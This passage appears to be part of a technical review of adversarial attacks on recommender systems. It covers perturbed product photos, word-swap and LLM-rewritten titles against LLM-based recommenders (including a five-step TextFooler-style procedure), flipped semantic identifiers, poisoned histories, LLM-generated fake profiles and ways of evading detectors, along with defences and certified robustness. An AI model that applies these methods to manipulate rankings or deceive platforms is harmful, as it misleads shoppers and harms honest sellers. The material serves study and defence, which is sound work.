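AMR hardens the recommender rather than the network that extracts image features, but it did badly against pixel attacks in Liu and Larson's tests. On Amazon, the insider attack put new items in the top five for 75% of users with AMR and 27% with VBPR. On Tradesy, the figures were 29% and 8%. Liu and Larson's formulas for AMR perturb the model's parameters instead of the image features, so this may not be quite the method that Tang and colleagues proposed.

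Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* that AMR gave no protection when an attacker altered pixels to disrupt the rankings.

The likely reason is the size of the feature changes. In the sandal experiment, the strongest attack had a mean squared change of 0.135 over 2,048 features, which is a shift of length about 17. AMR worked best with training budgets of 0.1 and 1. The studies may have scaled their features differently, but a gap that wide suggests that AMR prepares a model for much smaller shifts than a barely visible change to a photograph can cause.

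### Compressing, cleaning and detecting pictures

Image compression discards fine detail and might discard the perturbation with it. Liu and Larson tried JPEG compression and storing colours with fewer bits, each at several strengths, and checked whether the attacked item fell back to the hit rate of an ordinary new item. It almost never did under the insider attack. The expert attack was easier to undo, but not consistently, and the strongest settings left little of the product visible. Because platforms often compress uploads anyway, a realistic test should still include compression. Anelli and colleagues saved their altered pictures in a lossless format because compression can weaken an attack.

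Yin and colleagues trained a network on pairs of clean and attacked images to reconstruct the clean one. Its loss compares both the pixels and the features that ResNet-50 computes at several layers. Comparing features matters because a perturbation too faint to see in the pixels grows as it passes through ResNet-50. The reconstructed image then goes to the recommender, which needs no changes.

They tested an attack that alters pictures throughout the catalogue to make the rankings worse, which a single seller couldn't do. The table gives hit rates at 10 for VBPR on Amazon Men, with each hidden item ranked against 100 others:

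| Pictures | No defence | AMR | Reconstruction | Reconstruction with random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.6% | 42.7% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Single-step attack | 2.9% | 2.6% | 41.0% | 40.9% |
| Multi-step attack | 0% | 0% | 8.9% | 27.2% |

Reconstruction alone almost cancelled the single-step attack, but under the multi-step attack it left the recommender no better than a random order, which would score 9.9%. Resizing each cleaned picture by a random amount and padding the edges recovered much of the loss.

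The paper also reports results for DVBPR, but every hit rate is about 1.11 times the matching figure for VBPR, on both datasets and under every attack and defence. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, so the DVBPR results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The attacks were also computed against the recommender without the reconstruction network. An attacker who knew about that network could backpropagate through it and average over many random resizings. The 27.2% is therefore probably an optimistic estimate, though no one has tried such an attack.

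The same system flags a picture as attacked if it differs too much from its cleaned version in a learned feature space. At ε = 16, it classified 94.6% of the Amazon Men pictures correctly when about half of them were attacked. Real catalogues would contain a far smaller share of attacked pictures. If one picture in 1,000 were attacked and the error rate were the same for attacked and clean pictures, the system would raise about 95 correct alarms and 5,400 false ones in a catalogue of 100,000 pictures.

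None of these defences addresses the picture of shoes with popular jeans, because it contains no added noise to remove and a shop might take such a picture honestly. Liu and Larson also made a more natural version, in which the two products appear together in one scene, but didn't test it at scale because each picture took too long to make. Diffusion models, which generate realistic pictures by removing noise step by step, could make this faster. A seller could generate many plausible scenes and keep whichever ranked best, without knowing anything about the image network. A filter trained to recognize added noise probably wouldn't flag the result.

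## Perturbing text, tags and identifiers computed from content

A seller who uploads a product's photograph usually writes its title and description too. The seller can perturb this text by replacing words with near-synonyms, since a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount as a pixel value can. Some newer recommenders compute an item's identifier from its content, so changing the content can also change the identifier.

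### Noise on tag vectors

The earliest work in this area perturbed learned vectors for tags. Chen and Li (2019), in *Adversarial Tensor Factorization for Context-Aware Recommendation*, studied a system that suggests tags for a user to attach to an item. The data form a three-way table, with a 1 wherever user p has given item q the tag r. The model scores a tag by adding three inner products:

score = u · v + u′ · t + v′ · t′

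where u and u′ are two vectors for the user, v and v′ two for the item, and t and t′ two for the tag. Their method, ATF, applies APR's noise to all six vectors and trains the model to rank a tag the user really chose above one the user didn't. The product u · v is the same for every tag, so it cancels when the model compares two tags. Noise on u and v therefore has no effect on the ranking, and only the other four vectors matter.

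ATF suggested tags more accurately than three standard tensor models on film and music data. These tests added no noise to the trained model, so they don't show whether ATF resists an attack. An outsider couldn't change a tag's vector directly but could attach false tags to items, which would change the training data much as fake ratings do.

Attributes such as a film's genre or a user's age group can also have learned vectors, and the same method would apply to them. *Enhancing the robustness of neural collaborative filtering systems under malicious attacks* (2018) uses staged training and randomness to defend a neural recommender against an attacker who knows its algorithm and parameters. But it adds noise to the user and item vectors, so it belongs with the work on latent factors.

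### Choosing which word to change

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, edited the titles of target items to attack four recommenders built on language models. One of these, RecFormer, represents a user by the text of the items in their history. The attack changes only item content and happens after training, so it takes effect as soon as the recommender processes the new title.

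They borrowed methods that researchers had developed to fool text classifiers. A typical word-level attack works like this:

1. Remove each word of the title in turn and see how much the target's score changes, to find the words that matter most.
2. List possible replacements for the most important word. TextFooler uses words with similar vectors, and BertAttack uses words that a language model predicts would fit the context.
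3. Discard any replacement that has a different part of speech or moves the vector for the whole title too far from the original.
4. Query the recommender with each remaining version and keep the one that raises the target's score most.
5. Repeat with the next word until the attack reaches its goal or runs out of words.

Suppose three replacements for a word would raise the score by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, and the edited titles would have cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60 with the original. An attacker who requires a similarity of at least 0.8 would choose the second replacement, because it raises the score more than the first and the third falls below the threshold.

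The third step is meant to preserve meaning, but a new title can have a similar vector and still be false. "Cotton" and "linen" appear in similar sentences, so swapping them might barely move a title's vector but would misdescribe a shirt. A better test would be whether the new title is still true of the product. If it is, the ranking shouldn't change much, because the product hasn't changed. This is close to the original idea of an adversarial example.

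### What three or four words did

The table shows the share of users with a target item in RecFormer's top 50, averaged over a random 10% of the items. The model had not been trained on these Amazon datasets.

| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 0.46% | 0.44% |
| Words of praise added | 0.24% | 0.39% | 0.44% |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT to be more attractive | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.55% |
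| Typos (DeepwordBug) | 1.49% | 2.13% | 1.60% |
| Similar words (TextFooler) | 1.55% | 2.84% | 2.23% |

Praise didn't help here, and a more attractive title helped only a little. The large gains came from methods that tested each change on the recommender. TextFooler changed between three and four words per title on average and needed 84 to 104 queries.

Three or four changed words is a lot for a product title, although Zhang and colleagues call the changes subtle. TextFooler's titles scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on a measure of word overlap where an unchanged title scores 1. Judging by how well a language model could predict them, they were about as fluent as the originals on two datasets and noticeably less fluent on Beauty.

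The recommender's overall accuracy hardly changed, which the study cites as evidence of stealth. This may hold only when a single seller cheats. A random 10% of items would normally fill about five of the 50 places in a user's list. If they all gained as much as the average target did on Beauty, they would fill about 31, leaving far less room for other items.

The edits exploited quirks of particular language models. TALLRec and CoLLM are both built on LLaMA, and titles optimized against one also worked on the other. On the Beauty dataset, titles optimized against TALLRec raised CoLLM's average predicted probability that a user would want the item from 21.6% to 27.3%. The same titles reduced the items' exposure in RecFormer, which uses a different language model, from 0.14% to 0.04%. An attacker who guesses the wrong language model could therefore reduce the product's exposure.

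Training RecFormer on the platform's own data gave it some protection. On Beauty, TextFooler then raised exposure about fourfold, from 0.45% to 1.89%, instead of sixfold. In the same test, four kinds of fake-profile attack left the targets' exposure between 0.40% and 0.43%, slightly lower than with no attack. This is plausible for a model that relies mainly on text, since a few extra interactions don't change an item's title.

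As a defence, Zhang and colleagues had a language model correct spelling and odd word choices in every title. On Beauty, this removed 92% of the gain from typos but only 35% of the gain from TextFooler, whose substitutes are correctly spelled words that fit the sentence and so leave little to correct.

### Rewriting the whole description

Sellers can change more than a few words, since platforms let them write what they like about their own products. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) trains a language model to rewrite descriptions so that the products rank higher. The recommender stays frozen and the attacker adds no interactions, so this attack also changes only content.

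Training has two phases. The language model first learns the style of product descriptions from the whole catalogue. It then trains on the sum of its usual text loss and a promotion loss, which for user u and target i is

max( R_u − ŷ_ui + margin, 0 )

where R_u is the highest score that the user gives any item. The loss pushes the target towards the top of every user's list, while the text loss keeps the language fluent. An attacker who can't compute the recommender's gradients trains a surrogate to imitate its scores.

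During the second phase, the language model only encodes descriptions as vectors and writes no text. Because the promotion loss depends on those vectors, training could lower it by changing how the model encodes a description, without teaching the model to choose better words. Oh and colleagues nevertheless report significant gains in rank on three datasets and four recommenders, and human evaluators found the rewritten text realistic. They also gave a larger language model a few examples instead of training it, which produced more fluent text but slightly smaller gains.

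Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, attacked recommenders that have no item IDs. These models compute each item's initial vector from its text, which lets them recommend a new product immediately but also gives the seller more influence. Their attack, TextSimu, rewrites a product's text to resemble that of popular products. It first finds popular items with similar descriptions and extracts their most important keywords. Five language-model agents with different personas then write their own versions, combine them, and revise the result according to how often the recommender shows the item.

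The poisoned text enters the training data, but the attacker adds no interactions. The table gives the hit rate at 50 for unpopular targets in the Beauty data, which had almost no chance of being recommended beforehand:

| Attack | MoRec | RecFormer |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Text copied from a random item | 0.22% | 0.64% |
| TextRecAttack (word changes chosen by their effect on the ranking) | 0.46% | 2.94% |
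| Oh and colleagues, trained version | 0.87% | 5.88% |
| TextSimu | 2.81% | 7.42% |

TextFooler's failure here is surprising because it worked well in the title experiments. Wang and colleagues think the recommender is insensitive to small changes in the text, but their results suggest otherwise, because TextRecAttack also changes individual words and did about 25 times as well on RecFormer. The more likely reason is that TextRecAttack, like the title attacks, kept the changes that improved the ranking, so the choice of words seems to matter more than how many change.

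The data also favour attacks on text. Beauty has 20,663 interactions from 13,952 users, or about 1.5 each, so the models had little behaviour to learn from. Office, the largest dataset, has fewer interactions than users, and TextSimu reached only 0.9% to 1.3% of its users. The paper's nDCG figures are another reason for caution. A target in the top 50 contributes at least 0.18 to nDCG, so with one target per list, nDCG should be 18% to 100% of the hit rate. For MoRec on Beauty, the printed values are more than three times the hit rate, but applying the scaling factor in the table's caption makes them far too small.

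An attacker doesn't need an advanced model to do the rewriting. On RecFormer, TextSimu reached 8.57% of users with an open model of 8 billion parameters, 7.42% with GPT-4o mini, and 6.43% with a model of 2 billion parameters. Adding fake users, so that the attack changed both content and interactions, raised the GPT-4o mini figure to about 9.9%.

Wang and colleagues also propose a detector that gives the first part of a description to a language model, which writes several endings. If the real ending closely resembles them, a language model probably wrote it. The detector also checks how much the item's recommendations change when a generated ending replaces the real one. It caught 92.5% of the attacked texts on Beauty, and 94.8% of the texts it flagged were attacks. A harder test would include descriptions that honest sellers wrote with a language model, since these would also look machine-written.

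Reviews work differently because other users write them. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, ARG, which uses reinforcement learning to generate convincing fake reviews. It needs both fake text and fake training interactions. The attack in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) also uses both. It rewrites the target's title to imitate items that a surrogate model tends to recommend, then adds made-up interaction histories in which the target appears alongside helpful items.

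### When the identifier comes from the content

Generative recommenders weaken the argument against perturbing IDs, which was that IDs are arbitrary labels with no meaningful distance between them. These recommenders give each item a semantic identifier, a short sequence of codes computed from its content, and recommend an item by generating its codes one at a time, as a language model generates words.

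The codes come from quantization, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Suppose an item's text and picture give the vector x = (0.45, 0.20), and the list has two entries, or codewords: A = (0, 0) and B = (1, 0). The vector is closer to A, so the item's first code is A. The boundary between the two lies where the first coordinate is 0.5:

| Change to the first coordinate | New vector | First code |
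|---|---|---|
| None | (0.45, 0.20) | A |
| +0.04 | (0.49, 0.20) | A |
| +0.06 | (0.51, 0.20) | B |

A small change to the content therefore either does nothing or replaces the code completely. The shortest move that reaches the boundary is

( ‖x − B‖² − ‖x − A‖² ) / ( 2‖B − A‖ )

which is 0.05 here. An item that sits exactly on codeword A would have to move ten times as far. Ordinary gradients don't help the attacker find the boundary, because the code stays constant on either side of it and the gradient is zero. But an attacker who knows the codewords can aim for the boundary directly.

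The flip can change the item's ranking substantially. Suppose, after a certain history, the model gives code A a probability of 0.6 and code B 0.1, and gives the item's second code 0.5 in either case. Flipping the first code from A to B lowers the item's probability from 0.30 to 0.05. An attacker would want the opposite change, from an unlikely code to a likely one.

The second code will often change too. In residual quantization, which the recommenders below use, the second code describes what remains after subtracting the first codeword. The remainder is (0.45, 0.20) before the flip and (0.51, 0.20) − (1, 0) = (−0.49, 0.20) afterwards. If the second list contains C = (0.5, 0.2) and D = (−0.5, 0.2), the identifier changes from A–C to B–D. Both pairs of codewords add up to (0.5, 0.2), so two identifiers with no codes in common can stand for exactly the same content.

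Nearness between semantic identifiers therefore only partly reflects how similar the items are. Items that share their first code have something in common, but items with different codes may be just as similar. The numbers are still labels, so code 104 is no closer to 105 than to 7. An attacker still can't meaningfully add δ to the identifier, but can add it to the content before quantization.

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang of the title attacks) includes related products that share a code and others that don't. A digital angle gauge (104, 196, 253) and a digital caliper (104, 186, 66) have the same first code. A set of precision blocks, which machinists also use for measuring, has the codes 159, 90 and 206, none of which appear in the other two products.

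### AlignPoison leaves the codes alone

*AlignPoison* tests whether recommenders that generate semantic identifiers are still vulnerable to poisoned interactions. The attacker can only add false histories to the training data and can't change item text, prompts or the system that assigns the identifiers, so the paper doesn't test whether a seller could change an item's identifier by editing its description.

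Each false history ends with a popular item, called the trigger, followed by the target. After retraining, the model should recommend the target to people who have just interacted with the trigger. To choose the items that come before the trigger, the attack queries the recommender and looks for short sequences after which the trigger is already a likely recommendation. It favours sequences of items that the recommender often shows.

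The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often the target appeared in the top ten. "Random" means that random items came before the trigger:

| Dataset | Random, 0.5% false histories | AlignPoison, 0.5% | Random, 1% | AlignPoison, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 19.9 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

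Much of the increase depends on the trigger. With 1% false histories but no trigger, the increase was only 0.1 points on the industrial data and 1.3 points on the videos. Choosing the earlier items well helped more with the smaller budget on the two product datasets, and about equally with both budgets on the videos. On the office data with 1% false histories, well-chosen items made almost no difference to the top ten and did slightly worse than random items in the top five.

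These large increases apply only to histories that end with the trigger. If 1% of users had such a history, an increase of 36.7 points would put the target in front of fewer than 0.4% of all users. But those may be the users a seller wants to reach if its product goes with the trigger.

On the office data at 0.5%, choosing the earlier items by popularity alone raised the target's top-three rate by 4.8 points, less than the 10.0 points from choosing them at random. Using only the trigger's rank raised it by 11.2 points, and combining the two rules raised it by 16.6.

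Zhang and colleagues also ran a detector designed to find fake profiles. When set to flag 1% of genuine users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about the same share as flagging accounts at random would catch.

They describe the weakness as specific to how these models generate codes, but they didn't test the same attack on a recommender with arbitrary IDs. IndirectAD, described earlier, also exploits a link between a trigger and a target, and it works on MF. In one of their examples, poisoning moved a metal clamp from outside the top 50 to first place for someone who had just interacted with the digital caliper. The clamp's codes (193, 239 and 110) don't match any of the caliper's, so the model had learned the link from the false histories rather than from similar identifiers.

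## How large each perturbation is, who can make it and who would notice

Researchers call nearly all of these perturbations small, but they measure them in different units: accounts, clicks, vector lengths, pixel steps and words. The table gives one tested budget of each kind, a yardstick for judging it, and what the attacker would have to control:

| Perturbation | Tested budget | Compared with | What the attacker must control |
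|---|---|---|---|
| Fake profiles (Yelp) | 58 accounts with 21 ratings each | 0.5% of users, but nearly three fake ratings for each genuine rating of the target | New accounts |
| Edited history (MovieLens 1M) | 2 films replaced | 1.2% of an average history | The victim's session or device |
| Latent factors (Yelp) | A shift of length 0.5 | Roughly 9% to 27% of a typical vector's length | The operator's stored parameters |
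| False gradients (federated MovieLens 100K) | 1 participant | 0.1% of users | A participating device |
| Image features (Amazon) | A shift of length 0.1 | A shift of about 17 from altering the pixels in another study | The operator's stored feature vectors |
| Pixels (Amazon) | 32 steps per value | 12.5% of the range | The seller's own listing |
| Title words (Amazon) | 3 to 4 words | Word overlap with the original title falls from 1 to between 0.51 and 0.64 | The seller's own listing |

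### Equal budgets, unequal effects

The same ε can describe changes of very different sizes. Pixel budgets usually limit the change to each value separately, whereas He and colleagues limited the total length of each latent vector's shift. Moving every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 8 steps out of 255 changes each value by 0.03, but the whole change has a length of 12. If 0.03 were the limit on total length, an even change could move each value by only 0.00008.

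The length of the original vector matters too. A shift of 0.5 is a quarter of the length of a vector of length 2, but a twelfth of the length of a vector of length 6. Dividing ε by the vector's length would make budgets easier to compare, but it wouldn't account for the direction of the shift or the gap between competing items. In the earlier two-item example, a budget of 0.05 reduced the margin by about 0.124, enough to reverse a margin of 0.1 but only about 2.5% of a margin of 5. It would therefore be most useful to compare the change in the margin with the margin itself.

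It is similarly unclear whether to state an account budget as a number of accounts or as a share of all users. As the one-factor example showed, the answer depends on how the model treats blanks. When the model ignored them, one fake account raised the item's factor from 0 to 0.33, whatever the size of the platform. If the model counted blanks as weak zeros, reaching 0.33 would take about 101 fake accounts for an item with 10,000 blanks and about 1,001 for one with 100,000. Both are about 1% of users, so a percentage makes sense for this kind of model, but it can make an attack on a model that ignores blanks look harder than it is.

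Mao and colleagues point out that their smallest budget, 0.05% of users, would mean 500 accounts on a platform with a million users. Their experiments used between 1 and 15 accounts. Even if the percentage is the same, it is harder to make 500 accounts behave like separate people than five.

### What each kind of access allows

A seller's own listing is the easiest thing to change, since the seller has permission to edit it. Sellers can promote their own product through its picture or title but can't edit a competitor's listing to lower its ranking, whereas fake accounts can rate any item up or down.

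An attacker needs no special access to register accounts, but platforms often limit how many accounts one device or internet address can register. The attacker may also have to buy something with each account before its ratings count. An attacker who edits existing histories has to gain access to each victim's session or device separately.

Only the operator, or an intruder who gets past much stronger protections, can change stored parameters or feature vectors. The item vectors in federated systems, described earlier, are the exception.

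An attacker who controls an input must also know what to change. The strongest pixel attack in Liu and Larson's experiments needed every user's vector as well as the listing, and the title attacks involved testing edits on the recommender. Ge and colleagues note that explanations can also reveal how a recommender works. Counterfactual explanations are especially useful to an attacker because they show which change would have altered the recommendation. For example, "you would not have seen this if you hadn't bought that" gives an attacker some of the information they would otherwise have to estimate.

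### Who looks at the altered data?

Shoppers see altered photographs and titles, so it still makes sense to test whether people notice those changes. If an attacker edits a user's history, the user may also notice a purchase they never made. Fake accounts mainly have to get past the platform's fraud checks.

*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) describes several kinds of evidence that detectors use. The oldest methods compute statistics for each account, such as the number of ratings and how far they differ from each item's average. Others compare the text of an account's reviews with that of typical users, or look for groups of accounts that rated the same items. Timing can also reveal an attack, because accounts that one person controls may all become active within a short period.

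A detector that flags only unusually large deviations from average ratings can miss a fake account that stays unusually close to them. Suppose the account rates 20 films at exactly their average and gives five stars to the target film, which averages three. Its mean deviation is 2/21, or about 0.1 stars. Few real people agree with the crowd that closely, yet the detector would rank this account among the least suspicious.

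Something like this may have happened when Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD, their attack that links a target to an easier item called the trigger. They used a published detector called "Catch the Black Sheep", which spreads suspicion from one account to others through the items they share. Its AUC, here the chance that it ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one, never exceeded 0.22, which they describe as extremely low. Guessing would score 0.5, so the detector separated the two groups fairly well but ranked them backwards. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of at least 0.78, but a defender would have to know to reverse them, and doing so might hide other kinds of attack.

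### Giving up effect for concealment

Mao and colleagues also built a detector aimed at IndirectAD's main weakness, the unusual pairing of trigger and target. It scores each account by how often the pairs of items in its profile occur together in the whole dataset. They then weakened the attack by putting both items in only some of the fake profiles. These are the results on Amazon book data with a budget of 0.1% of users:

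| Attack | Fake profiles containing both items | Intended audience with the target in their top 20 | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues' older attack | – | 0.31% | 0.60 |
| IndirectAD | 100% | 0.74% | 0.72 |
| IndirectAD | 70% | 0.55% | 0.67 |
| IndirectAD | 50% | 0.61% | 0.72 |
| IndirectAD | 30% | 0.40% | 0.61 |

Pairing the items in only 30% of the profiles made the attack about as hard to detect as the older one, but reduced its effect by 45%. Pairing them in 50% of the profiles made the attack less effective than the full version but just as easy to detect. With about ten fake accounts, one or two unusual profiles can change the AUC noticeably.

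Even the highest AUC in the table, 0.72, wouldn't be much use by itself. On average, 28% of real users would still rank as more suspicious than a given fake account, which is 5,600 people on a platform with 20,000 users.

### Language models and recent detection figures

Language models can now give fake accounts believable personalities. Swarup and colleagues describe Agent4SR, in which a language model invents a person, writes 10 to 20 reviews of other items with ratings that fit this person's tastes, and then gives the target item the top rating. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) extends an earlier profile generator to recommenders that also use side information, and reports strong attacks that remain stealthy.

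Coordination between accounts may be harder to disguise than any one profile. The detector TH-GNN therefore combines review text, the network of users and items, and the time between each user's reviews. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use one agent to direct others, which switch roles during the attack. They report that this makes representative detectors less effective and promotes the target more than earlier attacks did. An attacker could also spread the activity over several months, but would then wait longer for the result.

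TH-GNN's reported detection rates are inconsistent with each other. On MovieLens 1M, it supposedly caught 83% of the Agent4SR accounts and wrongly flagged 4.4% of real users. The smallest attack used about 30 fake accounts among 6,040 real users. At those rates, the detector would catch 25 fake accounts and flag 266 real users, so fewer than one in ten flagged accounts would be fake.

The paper gives an average F1 of 0.82 for this test. F1 combines the share of fake accounts caught with the share of flagged accounts that are fake, and is high only when both are high. But the figures above imply an F1 of about 0.16 at the lowest budget and 0.61 at the highest budget, 5%. For every detector and attack, the average false-alarm rate is also identical to three decimal places on all four datasets, which separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce. The comparison is therefore not good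 evidence of how well any of these detectors works.

The test may also have made some fake accounts too easy to find. Each could rate up to 10% of the catalogue, which is 15,200 books in the largest dataset, where the average user reviewed about nine. Counting reviews alone would catch an account that rated that many.

The more believable results described earlier are mixed. The detector tested against AlignPoison did about as well as chance, while the one tested against TextSimu caught most of the rewritten descriptions. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector it was tested against, so an attacker who knew about the detector might do better.

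### A guarantee that doesn't depend on spotting fakes

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid this contest between attackers and detectors. The method many times draws a random sample of users and trains a recommender on those users' ratings alone. In the default setting, each recommender votes for one item for every user in its sample. The system then shows each user the ten items with the most votes. If there are only a few fake accounts, many samples contain none of them, and the attacker cannot change the votes from those samples.

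On MovieLens 100K, each recommender is trained on a sample of 200 of the 943 users. After an attacker adds one account, 79% of the recommenders that serve a given user were trained without it. For every 100 clean votes, the attacker might have influenced about 27 others, and the proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker controls all 27.

Suppose one user's ten recommended items have 15, 12, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 of every 100 clean votes, and no other item has more than one. To push out five of the ten, the attacker would have to raise five other items from 1 vote to 7, which takes 30 votes. One fake account gives the attacker only 27, so at least six of the original items will survive. Two accounts give the attacker about 61 votes, which reduces the number of items guaranteed to survive to three. With three accounts the number is one, and with four it is zero.

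The general condition for at least r items to survive, when each recommender casts one vote and the system shows N items, is roughly

v_r > (V_c + δ) / c for some c from 1 to N − r + 1

where v_r is the share of clean votes for the user's r-th strongest original item, V_c is the combined share of c competing items, and δ is the attacker's votes relative to the clean ones. The competing items are the weakest c of the N − r + 1 strongest outsiders. With e fake accounts among n real users and samples of s,

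δ = [ n / (n + e) ] · [ C(n + e, s) / C(n, s) ] − 1

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users from n. The true vote shares would require training a recommender on every possible sample, so PORE trains 100,000 and uses cautious statistical bounds. The chance of an incorrect guarantee for even one user is at most 0.1%.

These formulas limit how many fake accounts the default guarantee can cover. With 11 fake accounts on MovieLens 100K, δ exceeds 12. The attacker could then give ten outside items more votes than any original item could have, so PORE can't guarantee any recommendation to anyone. On MovieLens 1M, with samples of 500 from 6,040 users, this happens at 28 fake accounts, or about 0.5% of users. Fang and colleagues' attack on Yelp data reached about 2,600 people with a similar percentage of fake accounts.

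Even when the guarantee is zero, a real attack might not remove everything, because the proof assumes that one fake account in a sample of 200 can rate every item and dictate a recommender's vote. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting ratings per account, or using knowledge of the specific recommender, could give stronger guarantees. Their proof already does better than an older guarantee for classifiers, which fell to zero with a single fake account when they applied it to recommendations on MovieLens 10M.

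### What the guarantee costs, and what it leaves out

The cost in accuracy was small. The table gives precision at 10, the share of the ten recommended items that the user had really rated in the hidden test data, without any attack:

| Dataset | Item-based, single model | Item-based, PORE | BPR, single model | BPR, PORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 33.1% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens 1M | 27.0% | 26.3% | 32.4% | 36.3% |

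These tests used samples of 300 and 1,000 users, which are larger than the default. At those sizes, the guarantee would run out at 7 and 14 fake accounts. Jia and colleagues found similar accuracy across the sample sizes they tried. Much smaller samples would extend the guarantee, but eventually they would contain too little data for good recommendations.

The more obvious drawback is the amount of computation. Training 100,000 small recommenders is feasible for a few thousand users, and the training can run in parallel. For MovieLens 10M, Jia and colleagues reduced the number to 1,000, each trained on 5,000 users. A service with millions of users and frequent retraining would need much more computation.

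The guarantee also doesn't cover the most common use of fake profiles, promoting one item. Even if nine of a user's ten recommendations survive, the tenth can be the attacker's product, and this could happen to every user at once. A useful certificate against promotion would limit how many users could be shown the target item. Jia and colleagues leave this for future work.

The calculation bounds the effect of adding fake users to a clean rating matrix, but an operator who suspects that some existing accounts are fake doesn't have a clean matrix to start from.

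### From public datasets to live services

There is little evidence from live services. Xing and colleagues tested forged requests, as described earlier, and Mao and colleagues mention that Yang and colleagues attacked sites including YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. According to Jia and colleagues, this second attack injected fake co-visitations, making it look as though the same people had viewed two items. This can affect "people who viewed this also viewed" lists.

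Real services responded to false behaviour in these tests, but the tests don't show whether the same attacks would still work, or whether the optimized profiles, edited titles or altered photographs in later papers would work on those services.

Documented manipulation is also hard to interpret. Mao and colleagues mention the fake accounts that have spread misinformation on Facebook and Twitter. Registration checks evidently miss many such accounts, but a fake account can spread a message by posting it, without changing anyone's recommendations. Companies could measure the accounts' effect on recommendations by comparing the output of models trained with and without the accounts they later removed. They have little reason to publish the results, which might embarrass them or help attackers.

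Offline experiments also leave out most of the obstacles an attacker would face on a live recommender. The experimenter adds fake rows directly to the training data, so nobody has to register an account, pass a bot check or buy anything. Mao and colleagues say that their results aren't direct evidence about large commercial platforms, and that using fewer accounts doesn't remove these other obstacles.

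The data can make attacks look harder as well as easier. Mao and colleagues dropped users and items with fewer than five interactions from their Amazon and Steam data, and Swarup and colleagues did the same with all their datasets. This removes the obscure items that a few fake ratings can move most easily. The remaining users all count as genuine, although some accounts in public review data may have been fake from the start. If a detector flagged one of these, it would count as a false alarm.

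Most experiments also stop after one round of training, before anyone has responded to the altered recommendations. Roy, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems*, describe how recommendations affect what people click and how those clicks become training data. Two promoted products with the same offline hit rate could therefore end up ranked differently, since one that people like could keep its position after the platform removes the fake accounts, while one that people ignore might sink again within days.
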